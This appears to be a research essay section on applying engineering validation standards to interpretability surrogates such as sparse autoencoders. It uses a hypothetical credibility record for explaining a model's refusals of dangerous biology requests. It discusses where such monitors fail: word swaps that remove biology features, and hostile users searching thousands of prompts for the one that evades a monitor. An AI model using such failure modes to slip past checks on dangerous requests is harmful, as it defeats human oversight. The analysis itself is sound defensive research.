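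The boxes also make the more alarming results harder to interpret. In one example, the sentence asks how someone could culture a sample, and four of the surrogate's eight most active features concern biology. Ladner and Althoff report that replacing "someone" with "somebody" removes all four from the top eight. But they found the altered activations by searching the region around the swap, and there might be no real sentence that produces them. The search shows that the guarantee fails in that region, but not that a user could trigger the failure.

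### Stating a validation domain for text

"English text" is too vague to serve as a validation domain. Developers could be more specific in at least three ways.

The clearest validation domain is a finite list of prompts. A template such as "What is 36 + 59?" with all pairs of two-digit numbers gives 8,100 prompts, and researchers can test the surrogate against the model on every one. They can then store any disagreements, as in a Safety Net. The guarantee applies only to this template, so it doesn't cover the same sum inside a story.

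A domain can also be a source of prompts, such as the requests that users sent in one month. Random samples from this source support the same statistics as held-out tests of an engineering surrogate, but the results no longer apply if users start writing differently. This definition also provides no test for whether a particular prompt belongs to the domain.

The third option is a region around tested prompts, like Ladner and Althoff's boxes. Listing sentences soon becomes impractical, since ten words with five choices each give almost ten million combinations. A box can contain all of them, along with activations that no sentence produces.

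The rate-of-change bound on an engineering surrogate's error has a counterpart for sparse autoencoders over short distances. If an autoencoder's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in its input, moving the activations by a distance $d$ can increase the reconstruction error by at most $(1+L)d$. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) applies this kind of argument to activations that shift when engineers remove some of a network's weights. However, many current surrogates keep only a fixed number of features, or only those above a threshold. Their output can jump when the set of kept features changes, so no finite $L$ exists.

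### Flagging unfamiliar prompts

Reconstruction error can serve as a warning during use. Suppose developers measure it on 999 prompts from the stated source and set an alarm for values above the 990th smallest. A new prompt from that source then sets off the alarm at most 1% of the time, by the ranking argument behind conformal prediction. This controls false alarms, but the developers still don't know how many unfamiliar prompts the alarm misses.

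*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) distinguishes a shift in the inputs from a shift in how inputs relate to the correct labels. Reconstruction error can reveal only the first, because it depends only on the activations.

A larger surrogate may still exceed its error bounds. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, larger autoencoders perform poorly in mostly the same contexts as smaller ones, and a linear function of the activations can predict over 90% of the error's size. The errors are therefore systematic, and developers shouldn't combine them as if they were independent noise.

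When an input falls outside an engineering surrogate's validated domain, the engineer runs the reference model and gets a better answer to the same question. Running the full network in place of an interpretability surrogate gives the network's exact output but doesn't explain it. If the surrogate was used to check whether a request concerned pathogens, that output doesn't replace the check, so developers would need another fallback, such as an intervention experiment, a separate classifier, human review or a refusal.

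### A sample credibility record

A hypothetical developer wants to show that a language model refuses dangerous biology requests because it recognises the topic. The refusal score is the model's score for refusing minus its score for complying. The developer requires that suppressing the topic features lower this score by at least 3. All the figures are invented, and the maturity scores use Sandia's scale from 0 to 3.

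| Entry | Record | Can the developer fill it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Context of use | Explain refusals; the replacement model proposes features and predicts the effect of suppressing them | Yes |
| Quantity of interest | Drop in the refusal score | Yes |
| Validation domain | English biology requests under 200 words, sampled from one month of use | Yes, as a source; no boundary for single prompts |
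| Application domain | All biology requests after release | Named, but the overlap is unknown |
| Error estimate | Predicted and measured drops differ by at most 1.2 on 300 random requests | Yes |
| Error bound | Blank | No, not for a whole model |
| Warning | Reconstruction error above the alarm level | False alarms only; missed cases unknown |
| Margin | Accept the explanation only if the predicted drop is at least 4.2 | Yes within the source, no outside it |
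| Maturity: code verification | 2 | Yes |
| Maturity: solution verification | 1 | Yes |
| Maturity: validation | 1 | Yes |
| Maturity: uncertainty | 0, because the developer trained only one surrogate | Yes |
| Maturity: representation | 1, because attention remains unexplained | Yes |
| Maturity: physics | Blank | No agreed counterpart |

The margin is the largest observed error, 1.2, and is added to the required drop of 3. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of requests from the same source have a larger error. For any one request, the developer could avoid the margin by suppressing the features in the network and measuring the drop.

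The record supports a modest claim about typical biology requests in one month, but not a claim that the model never complies for some hidden reason. That claim depends on the error bound, which is blank, and the overlap between the domains, which is unknown.

### Do the standards depend on smoothness and known physics?

A critic could object that this approach copies the form of engineering standards without the conditions that make them work. Prompts lack both the smoothness that justifies interpolation and the known laws that justify extrapolation.

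The point about smoothness is the weaker of the two. The Lipschitz bound in the small example held even though a unit switched on. Held-out tests, alarm levels and margins don't require smoothness either. Engineers handle abrupt changes such as buckling and boiling by testing more densely or approving a narrower range. US nuclear regulators have long accepted boiling formulas that are mostly fits to data, for use within stated limits.

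The lack of known laws is a more serious problem. Engineers can run experiments across the ranges of a boiling formula's perhaps six inputs, but nobody can cover the range of possible prompts, so something else has to justify predictions about untested cases. Compact proofs do this by reasoning from the weights, which are the network's complete equations, so there is no gap between the equations and the real system. So far they have worked only for very small networks.

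The comparison also fails when users are hostile. A user may try thousands of prompts to find the one in a hundred on which a monitor fails, whereas the loads in a storm aren't chosen to exploit a structure's weakest bolt. The statistical entries in the record are valid only if prompts are distributed as they were in the sample, so they offer little protection against such a user, but a bound proven for every prompt in the domain would still hold.
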